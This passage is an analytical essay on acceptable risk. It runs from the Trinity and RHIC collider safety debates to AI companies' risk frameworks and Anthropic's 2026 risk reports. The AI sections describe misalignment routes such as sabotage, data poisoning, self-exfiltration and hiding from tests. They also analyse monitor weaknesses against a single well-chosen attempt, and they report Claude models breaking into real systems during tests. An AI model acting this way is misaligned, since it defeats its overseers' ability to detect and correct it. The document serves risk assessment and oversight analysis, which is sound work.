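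The assumption about touching nuclei deliberately exaggerates the danger. Measurements in the 1950s confirmed that fusion was rarer than in this worst case. In *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*, Batzel (1975) reported a new calculation by the Livermore weapons laboratory. It assumed a 375-megaton explosion and fusion five times as likely as in the old worst case. Even then, the calculated reactions soon stopped, after adding less than 2.5% to the bomb's energy. Batzel called ignition "completely impossible".

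Exaggerating the known reactions doesn't help if the calculation leaves one out. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes such an omission in the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test of 1954. The Los Alamos designers expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they left out the contribution of one form of lithium. Fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. An error of that size, roughly two- to fourfold, could have exceeded a safety margin of 1.6, but not the much larger margin at the temperatures that bombs produce.

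### Where "three in a million" comes from

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in *The American Weekly*, a newspaper supplement. According to Buck, Compton had decided to stop the project if the chance of destroying the world was above three in a million, and the calculated chance came out slightly lower.

Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found no basis for this figure. The 1946 report contains no probability of disaster and nothing from which to derive one. The report concedes that the fire might spread in some more complicated way, and it calls for further work because its argument is complex and lacks experimental support.

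Bethe wrote in 1976 that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. In 2000, answering Kent through a colleague, Bethe suggested instead that Compton had made up the number "off the top of his head". Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* points out that many of the quotations in Buck's article repeat Compton's 1956 book almost word for word, so it is unclear how much of the interview took place. However, Compton apparently never disowned the figure, and Kent infers that Buck probably reported it correctly. If so, the figure is evidence of the risk Compton was willing to take, not of a risk that anyone had calculated.

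### What cosmic rays have already tested

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. People worried about three disasters. The collisions might create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. They might shift empty space into a different state, a change that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything. Or they might produce a strangelet, a speck of hypothetical matter that could convert ordinary nuclei into more of itself.

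The laboratory asked four physicists to investigate. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues relied mainly on theory. A strangelet would be dangerous only if strange matter were stable, small lumps of it lasted long enough and had a negative charge, and a collider could make them. Jaffe and colleagues considered each of these conditions unlikely.

They also argued from cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space. These have been colliding with each other and with everything else for billions of years, so nature has already run similar experiments. About 10^47 comparable collisions have taken place in the part of the universe that could have affected us by now, and none has changed the state of empty space. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10^11 collisions in ten years. If one collision in 10^47 were disastrous, RHIC's chance of causing a disaster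 would be

2 × 10^11 / 10^47 = 2 × 10^−36

Strangelets are harder to rule out this way. The Moon has no atmosphere to protect it and has survived some 10^28 collisions between iron nuclei. But Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, pointed out that any strangelet made when a cosmic ray hits the Moon would keep moving at nearly the speed of light and probably break apart in its next collision. In RHIC two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet might come out slowly enough to survive.

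Dar and colleagues therefore considered the rarer collisions between two cosmic rays in space. Any slow strangelets these collisions produced would end up in the gas that forms stars, and would later make those stars explode. Since astronomers see only a few stellar explosions per galaxy in a thousand years, Dar and colleagues calculated that the risk from RHIC was below 2 in a billion per year.

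This argument also has a gap, because some strangelets might decay before they reached a star but still last long enough to be dangerous on Earth. Jaffe and colleagues acknowledged this, but replied that no limit holds under "arbitrarily poor physics assumptions". They considered the theory sufficient without any limit from cosmic rays.

Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a further problem in 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years. Observers can only live on a planet that has survived, however lucky it was, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. They corrected for this with a model of when planets form. If disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. Their new limit on the risk was one in a trillion per year.

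### Multiplying a bound by the population

Kent multiplied the published limits by the world's population, which was then about 6 billion. The table applies this to four of them.

| Published limit on the risk from strangelets | Chance of disaster over ten years | Expected deaths at that chance |
|---|---|---|
| Brookhaven review, least cautious assumptions | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Dar and colleagues, main limit | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
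| Brookhaven review, more cautious assumptions | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
| Brookhaven review, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

Even these figures are optimistic. Kent notes that if the danger were as high as the Brookhaven limits allow, the Moon would still have had a 37% chance of surviving. By the rule of three, limits with 95% confidence would be three times as high.

The physicists had described their results very differently. Dar and colleagues wrote that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". At the highest risk their limit allows, running it for that long would have a 63% chance of destroying the Earth. The first version of the Brookhaven review put its most cautious limit at 1 in 10,000 and called this "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, the reviewers removed such remarks, tightened their limits tenfold and declined to say what risk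 would be acceptable. But Kent understands that the government had approved RHIC partly because of the first version, and the laboratory's website still linked to that version in April 2003.

Kent doubts that anyone would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. For anyone averse to risk, a 2 in 100 million chance of killing everyone is at least as bad, so the limit isn't reassuring by itself. Kent also objects that physicists and administrators chose the safety standard without involving the public or risk specialists. To match a British limit for nuclear waste, for example, the risk would have to be well below 10^−15 per year.

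De Rújula, who led CERN's panel on the question, called it "absurd" to multiply the limit by the population. A better reply is that the limit is the highest risk that the evidence from exploding stars allows, not an estimate of the actual risk. The figure of 120 deaths applies only if the risk is that high, and if current theory is right, the risk is zero. Kent accepts this, but points out that the case for safety then depends on the theory, whereas Dar and colleagues had presented their limit as sufficient.

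Others reply that an asteroid has roughly a one in a billion chance of wiping us out each year, so a smaller added risk hardly matters. Kent answers that everyone dies of natural causes eventually, but this wouldn't excuse an industry that killed 10,000 people a year.

### When the argument itself is wrong

If the theory has to carry the case, we need to know how far to trust it. Ord and colleagues start from the fact that a calculated risk assumes that the calculation is right. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument for safety is sound. A safety report gives P(X|A), the probability of disaster if A is true. The probability we need is

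P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|¬A)P(¬A)

where ¬A means that the argument is flawed. Suppose a report calculates a risk of one in a billion. We think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster if it is. Then

P(X) = 10^−9 × 0.999 + 10^−4 × 10^−3 ≈ 10^−7

The risk is about one in ten million, or 100 times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. Making the calculated risk smaller therefore barely changes the total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist at CERN, once spoke of a risk below 10^−40 for black holes at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). Replacing one in a billion with that figure lowers the total by only 1%.

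The weak point of this method is P(X|¬A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what value to use. In their example they use 1 in 1,000, which gives a total risk of about one in a million. If they had used one in a million instead, the total would be only 2 in a billion. A flawed argument can still reach the right conclusion. Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw in the case for RHIC's safety, but the risk they calculated after correcting it was still tiny.

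Some critics object that the method would forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the risks cancel. This reply works for pencils but not for colliders, because physicists have described specific ways in which a collision might cause a disaster, and nobody has described a way in which leaving the machine off would.

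### How often scientific arguments fail

Ord and colleagues divide possible flaws into three kinds: the theory may be wrong, the model may leave something out, or someone may make a mistake in the calculation.

Calculation errors are common even when lives depend on the result. Hospitals get about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding or copying. Castle Bravo is an example of a faulty model. Ord and colleagues cite Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age as an example of a faulty theory. He calculated 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the Earth from within.

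Frank Wilczek, one of the Brookhaven reviewers, argued that colliders couldn't make black holes, but according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), developments in string theory later undermined his assumptions. Kent's paper mistakenly gave the most cautious Brookhaven limit as twice its true value, and the error went uncorrected for twelve years.

Ord and colleagues use retractions to estimate a general error rate. One statistical study estimated that journals would retract between 1 and 10 papers in 1,000 if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the best journals. This is only a rough guide, because some retractions are for fraud, many serious errors never lead to one, and the study covered medical and biological research rather than physics. Still, 1 in 1,000 doesn't seem too pessimistic for a long argument. Dar and colleagues needed about 30 steps, and a 1 in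 10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error.

A second argument can reduce the danger if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. In a 2008 study, Steven Giddings and Mangano gave three reasons not to fear black holes at the LHC. Several theories predict that they would evaporate at once. If they didn't evaporate, they probably couldn't lose their electric charge either, and cosmic rays would long ago have made similar black holes that stopped inside the Earth without destroying it. And if they could lose their charge, any that grew fast enough to threaten the Earth would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

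If each of the three reasons had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that all three were wrong would be one in a billion. But they rely on overlapping physics, so the real chance must be higher, as with the hospital's two filters.

### The same calculation for a proof

Ord and colleagues' formula also applies to a mathematical proof. If A includes every assumption of the proof, P(X|A) is zero, and all the risk is in the second term. Suppose someone proves that a program never leaks a file, but there is a 1 in a million chance that the proof checker has a relevant bug, a 1 in 1,000 chance that the description of the processor is wrong, and a 1 in 100 chance that the specification misses a way to leak. The chance of at least one of these flaws is about 1.1%, and a perfect checker would barely reduce it.

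The dairy's calculation used the same formula with P(X|¬A) set to 1, because it counted every failure of the world model as spoiled cheese. This avoids having to guess that probability, and it still gave a useful limit for a single night. The same assumption is too strict to be useful when a whole planet is at stake, since an argument with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed would count as a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction.

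For a heuristic method, A is the claim that the reason for trusting the method is correct. P(¬A), the probability that this reason is wrong, will usually be larger than for a proof and harder to estimate, because nobody has listed the assumptions.

### Three rules for accepting a risk

The most familiar rule is to accept a risk if its probability times the loss is less than the benefit. This works well for driverless cars, because we can count their crashes. For the LHC, a risk of one in ten million would mean 650 expected deaths in a population of 6.5 billion, but the values of P(X|¬A) tried above would give anything from 13 to 6,500. Ord and colleagues also worked backwards from an acceptable number of deaths. If we would accept 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, P(X|¬A) would have to be below 0.15%. They knew of no argument that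 it was.

Estimates of the benefits also depend on guesses. Kent notes that RHIC might have some small chance of leading to a discovery that saves many lives, which could offset a small chance of disaster. But if we count everyone who might live in the next billion years, Kent estimates that a disaster would take roughly 10^17 lives, so even a one in a trillion risk would mean an expected loss of 100,000 lives. With numbers like these, people can justify almost any decision. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses a related objection known as Pascal's mugging, in which someone can block any project just by claiming that it might cause a large enough disaster. The paper replies that this objection hardly applies to AI, where the claimed probabilities are far from tiny.

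A different rule caps the probability of an irreversible loss, whatever the benefit. Compton's three in a million, if Buck reported it correctly, was such a cap, and some researchers now want AI companies to calculate a comparable figure. The public can debate a cap before anyone has a project to defend, and can do so without putting a value on the human race.

But if the probability is a guess, nobody can show that a project meets a strict cap. With a 1 in 10,000 chance that the safety argument is flawed, a cap of 10^−15 would require P(X|¬A), the probability of disaster given a flawed argument, to be below 1 in 100 billion. Regulators would have to forbid every project for which someone had imagined a disaster, or accept the report's own figure, which rewards whoever calculates the smallest number. A cap can also forbid the safer choice. Suppose an asteroid has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing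 everyone, and trying to deflect it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing everyone. A cap of 1 in a million would forbid the attempt. And if the cap applies to each project separately, a thousand projects at 1 in a million together carry a risk of about 1 in 1,000.

The remaining rule is to wait if waiting would provide information. Suppose a year of research has an even chance of exposing the danger if there is one. At a risk of one in ten million, that year would save about 325 expected lives, which seems worth delaying a collider. At two in a billion it would save six or seven, and whether to wait is less clear. The rule also doesn't settle when to stop waiting, because after each year we have to guess again how much another would reveal.

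Even so, waiting seems the best of the three rules for RHIC. The physics would have been just as interesting a year later, and Kent thinks that more theoretical work and a cautious series of early experiments could almost certainly have lowered the limits on the risk a great deal.

Waiting is harder to recommend when a rival may act first. Before Trinity, physicists could have measured how readily nitrogen fuses, as they did in the 1950s, but the measurements would have taken time during a war. According to Nautilus, Compton and Oppenheimer went ahead because they worried Germany was building a bomb too. But the German scientists doubted they could finish one in time to affect the war.

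## AI companies and regulators: what risk is accepted, and on what evidence

AI companies also cite rivals as a reason not to wait. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He accepts that the risks will never be zero but thinks the right choices can make them "very small". Regulators in some older industries state the acceptable risk as a probability, but AI companies rarely do.

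### Industries that set a number

| Field | Event | Highest acceptable frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Airliners | A failure that prevents safe flight and landing | About 1 in a billion flight hours |
| American nuclear reactors | Damage to the core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year |
| British workplaces | Death of a worker | 1 in 1,000 per worker per year |
| British industry | Death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 per person per year |

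The two British figures come from *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). Like the reactor figure, they are guidelines rather than strict legal limits.

Core damage is too rare to count at a single nuclear plant, so engineers calculate its frequency from more common events. For example, a plant might lose outside power once in 30 years. If both backup generators fail in 1 of every 1,000 outages, and staff can't restore power in time in 1 of every 10 of those cases, the expected frequency of core damage by this route is once in 300,000 years. Analysts get most of these numbers from records of power cuts and generator tests, and add up the frequencies of many such routes.

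The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. Counting only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three reactors at Fukushima, five cores have suffered serious damage. This rate of one per 4,000 reactor-years is 2.5 times the American figure, although the comparison mixes old and new designs from many countries. At Fukushima a single tsunami knocked out the power for all three reactors, and a calculation that treats failures as independent would not account for this.

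Aircraft parts such as valves have failure records, but software doesn't, and Butler and Finelli showed that no practical amount of testing could establish a failure rate of one in a billion hours. Regulators in aviation, the industry with the strictest numerical target, therefore rely on a heuristic for software. They don't ask for a failure probability, but require a development process that is stricter the more harm a fault could do.

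Deaths at work are common enough to count. In recent years, workplace accidents have killed about one British worker in 250,000 annually, far below the HSE's limit. Employers below the limit must still reduce risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which means taking a precaution unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to its benefit. Suppose a new valve would last 25 years and lower the yearly risk of death for each of 20 workers by 1 in 10,000. It would prevent 0.05 deaths on average. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the valve is worth £100,000. An employer would have to fit it at that price, and probably at twice that price, but not at £10 million.

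This rule is useful even when nobody knows the total risk, because a rough idea of how much a cheap precaution helps is enough to decide whether to take it.

### What AI rules and company frameworks require

The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Its Code of Practice (2025), which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed, describes one way to comply. Each company defines tiers of risk in advance, mainly by what a model can do, and then has to justify which tiers it considers acceptable and leave a safety margin. The company may add probability estimates, but the code doesn't set any.

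The companies' own frameworks work in much the same way.

| Document | What calls for stronger safeguards | What decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Tiers that each company defines | The company's own criteria, which it must justify |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) | "High" or "Critical" capability | Judgement that the safeguards are sufficient |
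| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) | Critical capability levels | Judgement, supported by a safety case |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3, 2026) | Capability thresholds | Judgement, explained in regular risk reports |

A capability threshold describes something a model could do. One of OpenAI's thresholds, for example, is whether a model could give people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. Testers can investigate this by giving people related tasks to do with and without the model. These tests don't measure how many people would try to make a weapon, or how often the safeguards would stop them.

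The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) states its risk ratings in words. It describes the risk of sabotage by an AI model as "very low but not negligible", and the risk from new kinds of biological and chemical weapons as low "but with substantial uncertainty". According to a footnote, Anthropic gives priority to forms of sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more. Anthropic doesn't give the starting likelihood, so an increase of half could be from 10% to 15% or from 0.01% to 0.015%.

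Anthropic assesses both marginal and absolute risk. Marginal risk is the risk its models add to that from everyone else's, and absolute risk is the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. The two can differ greatly. If ten companies offer equally dangerous models, a criminal turned away by one can go to the other nine. Each company's marginal risk is then close to zero, however great the danger from all ten together.

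The February report concludes that Anthropic's work passes "a societal cost-benefit test", because the risks are low and the work keeps the company in a position to do good. This reasoning resembles the rule of weighing probability times loss against benefit, but the report gives no figures for any of the three.

Companies can also change their capability thresholds, and Anthropic reworded two of its own in August 2026. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the new threshold for biological weapons covers only whether a model can replace scarce human experts, not other ways it might help. Companies were originally supposed to decide in advance what to do if a model reached a threshold. Mowshowitz now expects them to change any threshold that a seemingly harmless model crosses, and to act on an obvious danger that no threshold covers. Those decisions may be sensible,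 but outsiders can't predict them from the thresholds.

### How one company reached "low"

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) contains an unusually explicit argument about misalignment, which means that a model acts on aims its makers would reject. The report considers the danger that a model with wide access to an organisation's computers might tamper with systems or decisions and so make a later catastrophe more likely. It lists eight ways a model could do this, including by sabotaging safety research, corrupting the training data of future models and copying itself to outside computers. The argument covers Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model called Model 2.

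An online commentary, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, sets out the structure. For each kind of misalignment,

risk = probability that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of that harm not prevented

Suppose a serious form of the problem has a 1 in 100 chance of existing, would have a 1 in 10 chance of causing a catastrophe if it existed, and safeguards would stop half of these catastrophes. The overall risk is then 1 in 2,000. Anthropic uses words such as "unlikely" and "low" instead of numbers, and there is no agreed way to combine these words into an overall risk.

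Eight claims support the verdict. "Pervasive" misalignment would appear across a wide range of inputs, while "context-dependent" misalignment would appear only on particular ones.

| Claim | Main support | Where it rests on a heuristic |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to be good at hiding what they do | In tests they reason poorly without writing their reasoning down, and hide their actions badly | A model that could hide this ability might do so in the tests |
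| 2. Known misalignment does little expected harm | The known cases seem to come from trying too hard to finish a task | Deliberate underperformance is hard to detect |
| 3. Unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Experience with earlier models, and a range of alignment tests | New models must resemble old ones, and testers must notice problems |
| 4. Unknown context-dependent misalignment does little expected harm | Weaker versions of the same evidence, and the many steps a catastrophe would take | The dangerous context may be missing from the tests |
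| 5. Safeguards would probably prevent harm from the kinds in claims 2 and 4 | A model would make several attempts, and monitors would catch one | Nobody knows how many attempts it would make |
| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent harm from pervasive misalignment | Mostly the same safeguards | Misalignment this widespread would already have escaped notice |
| 7. The eight routes are enough to consider | A careful search for others | People can't list what they haven't thought of |
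| 8. Deliberately engineered misalignment poses little risk | It would be hard to hide, and few people would want it | This requires a guess about people's motives |

Every row contains a heuristic step, but claim 1 matters most, because several of the others treat a lack of evidence for serious misalignment as evidence that there is none. How strong that evidence is depends on how likely the tests are to catch a fault. Suppose we think there is a 5% chance that a model has a serious hidden fault, and the tests find nothing. If they would catch such a fault nine times in ten, our estimate should fall to about 0.5%. If the model can hide well and they would catch it only one time in five, the same result should lower our estimate only to about 4%. Anthropic lists as one of the report's limitations that models may be better at hiding than it believes.

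Claim 5 relies on the model making repeated attempts. If a monitor catches one attempt in ten, it has a 96% chance of catching a model at least once in 30 attempts, but a 10% chance of catching a model that makes one well-chosen attempt.

Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic would notice in time, and recent events give some reason for doubt. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes tests in which Claude models were supposed to attack simulated computers with no internet connection. A configuration error left them online, and they broke into real systems. In July, Anthropic reported three such incidents after searching about 141,000 records, but it had missed a set of records containing a fourth, from January. It then widened the search to 481 million records, with Claude itself reviewing the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found the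 same four incidents and no others as serious. Anthropic can evidently find such incidents when it looks hard enough, but the argument depends on their being found quickly.

On these claims alone, the risk from the listed routes would be "very low", but Anthropic rated it "low" to allow for its uncertainty. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had called a similar risk "very low, but not fully negligible", and the February verdict was almost the same. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company gave the cybersecurity incidents as a reason for raising the rating. The higher rating seems right, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the estimated risk rose by a tenth or a hundredfold.

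### An argument with a missing safeguard

The August report also revealed that an earlier argument had rested on a false assumption. In February, Anthropic rated the risk from known kinds of biological and chemical weapons as "very low but not negligible", and its listed safeguards included filters that block dangerous answers as a model writes them. But these filters did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by an outside reader, notes that Anthropic then revised its earlier rating for the worse.

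The conclusion may still have been right, since few contractors probably want a biological weapon. But this is the kind of flaw Ord and colleagues had in mind when they separated the calculated risk from the chance that the argument is wrong. The HSE's rule would also have required the company to fix it, even without an estimate of the total risk, because switching on an existing filter costs little.

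Outside reviewers can catch some of these flaws if they have access to enough information. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had extensive private data when it reviewed the August report's section on AI systems automating research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, but finds it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The best tests of models' ability to automate research no longer help much, because the models score near the top. A threshold is easier to measure than a probability, but experts can still disagree about whether a model has crossed it.

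The review of the misalignment argument was much more limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

### Whether to demand a number

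In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung propose tying capability thresholds to probabilities of harm. A company or regulator would first set the highest acceptable probability of a given harm, then work out which capabilities would push the risk above that limit.

Suppose a regulator accepts at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a model enables a biological attack, and 1,000 people a year would seriously try to use the model for one. To stay within that limit, the model can raise each person's chance of success by at most 1 in 10 million. The company should then apply stronger safeguards to any model that might help more than that. But nobody knows whether 1,000 people would try or 10, and no experiment with volunteers can measure so small a change.

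Because risk estimates are unreliable, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, and for now base most decisions on the capability thresholds.

Max Tegmark wants companies to go further and calculate the probability that a race to build AI more capable than people ends with people losing control. He calls this the Compton constant, after the physicist with the three-in-a-million limit. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Tegmark and three colleagues modelled a weaker AI system overseeing a stronger one as a game. At one fairly large gap in ability, the overseer succeeded 52% of the time in debates and 9% to 14% of the time in three other games. Tegmark has put the Compton constant at about 90%.

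That figure depends on games between existing models being a good guide to a real struggle for control. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), by contrast, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and reports a median estimate of 5% for the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The two questions differ slightly, but the gap between 5% and 90% supports the objection that nobody can estimate this number. Methods for estimating how often language models produce rare outputs don't help much either, because they need a fixed source of inputs and a way to recognise a catastrophe.

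Supporters of numerical limits reply that a company can't avoid choosing one. If it would stop at a 1 in 10 chance of catastrophe but not at 1 in a billion, its limit lies somewhere in between, whether or not it says where. People call both a 1 in 1,000 chance and a 1 in a million chance of killing everyone "low", but with a world population of about 8 billion, the first means 8 million expected deaths and the second means 8,000.

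This reply shows that companies must decide how much risk is acceptable, but not that they can estimate how much they are taking. They can set a limit without being able to make that estimate. A company could state its limit and then admit that its estimate runs from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50. That would be embarrassing, but more informative than calling the risk "low". A single precise figure would be worse than either, because it would reward the most optimistic modeller, as a strict cap on collider risks would.

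### What the public would accept

Public bodies set the risk limits for reactors and workplaces, while AI companies mostly set their own. Surveys suggest that many people would choose stricter ones. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published a survey of 2,000 American adults. It found that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% supported fast development without regulation.

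We can't derive a numerical limit on risk from these answers. "Proven safe" could mean a mathematical proof, a statistical bound or a long clean record, and respondents probably had different things in mind. A question about superhuman AI in general also differs from one about a particular medicine or job it might affect. Many researchers consider a 5% risk of extinction realistic, but the survey is still evidence against assuming that the public would therefore accept that risk.

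### Six weeks in exchange for two or three days

If nobody can estimate the risk well, a company can try to gain time to reduce it. In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for improving AI's abilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would not start the main training run for its next model until January, at least six weeks later than planned. The company wants to use the time to improve the model's alignment and better protect its parameters against theft. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision.

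StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reproduces the passage, in which Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the six weeks will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The figure, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate, comes from a model by the AI Futures Project, the AI forecasting nonprofit where Lifland works. The effect is small because research continues during the delay, and much of the progress towards later models goes on without the training run.

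Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the abilities of later ones. This wait is shorter than the six-week delay, but it applies to every new model. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the period when AI speeds up its own development, Lifland predicts that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months, if the requirement began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. Lifland's figures are all medians of very wide ranges.

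The two or three days measure only how much later the danger arrives, and the delay may be worth more than that because of how Anthropic uses it. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical staff from improving its models' abilities to alignment and related projects. Even if 100 of them did this for only six weeks, they would add about 12 person-years of work. Nobody knows whether 12 more person-years would solve enough of the remaining problems to lower the risk much.

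It is also unclear how much progress would be enough to end the delay. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying the delay could grow "if we are not satisfied" with progress by January, which leaves the company to judge when to end it. As with the colliders, waiting is most useful when people know what they hope to learn and what result would change their minds.

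### Proceed, proceed below a limit, or stop

Amodei favors continuing with many layers of imperfect protection, learning from what goes wrong, and slowing down when the protections fall behind. Amodei also argues that the chance of disaster from AI isn't fixed, because it depends on how carefully people build it. This is a good argument against treating any single probability as final. But a company can learn from a failure only if it notices the failure and survives it. Anthropic noticed and survived the break-ins during its cybersecurity tests, though it noticed them late. If a model took control of its own training, the company might neither notice nor survive it.

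Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that Amodei wants mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed organisations, and a block on models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". This would give the final decision to an outside body instead of the company that profits from the model, though officials would still have to judge whether the improvements were sufficient.

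Koessler and colleagues, and Tegmark more insistently, want decisions to depend on a stated level of risk, which the public could debate in advance. This would be hard to enforce, because two honest experts may differ a thousandfold about the chance that a new model will seize control, whereas an inspector can check a generator's test records. A regulator that required proof of a risk below one in a million would in effect ban the most capable models, since no existing method could prove this.

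Lifland prefers limits that an inspector can check to rules that depend on the quality of a company's safety argument. Lifland thinks disputes over whether to block a particular model are probably unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment. One limit that an inspector can check is a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. Such a cap is crude because it restricts harmless research along with dangerous research, but people can agree on whether a company has exceeded it.

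Lifland personally prefers to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate a long slowdown with China. The AI Futures Project has proposed postponing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Lifland wants to prevent AI that could end human civilisation until people know "with high confidence" how to build it safely. High confidence is a weaker condition than a guarantee. If regulators required a mathematical proof for a general-purpose assistant, the pause might never end, because nobody can write the specification that the proof would need.

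Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because other countries would continue and partly because AI could help medicine and the poor. Lifland's plan allows for other countries continuing. If talks fail and China is determined to race, American companies would resume development as slowly as they could without losing the race. The two disagree more deeply about how much time is needed. Amodei seems to think that a slowdown within the United States could make the risk very small, while Lifland expects that to take many years, far longer than the American lead over China.
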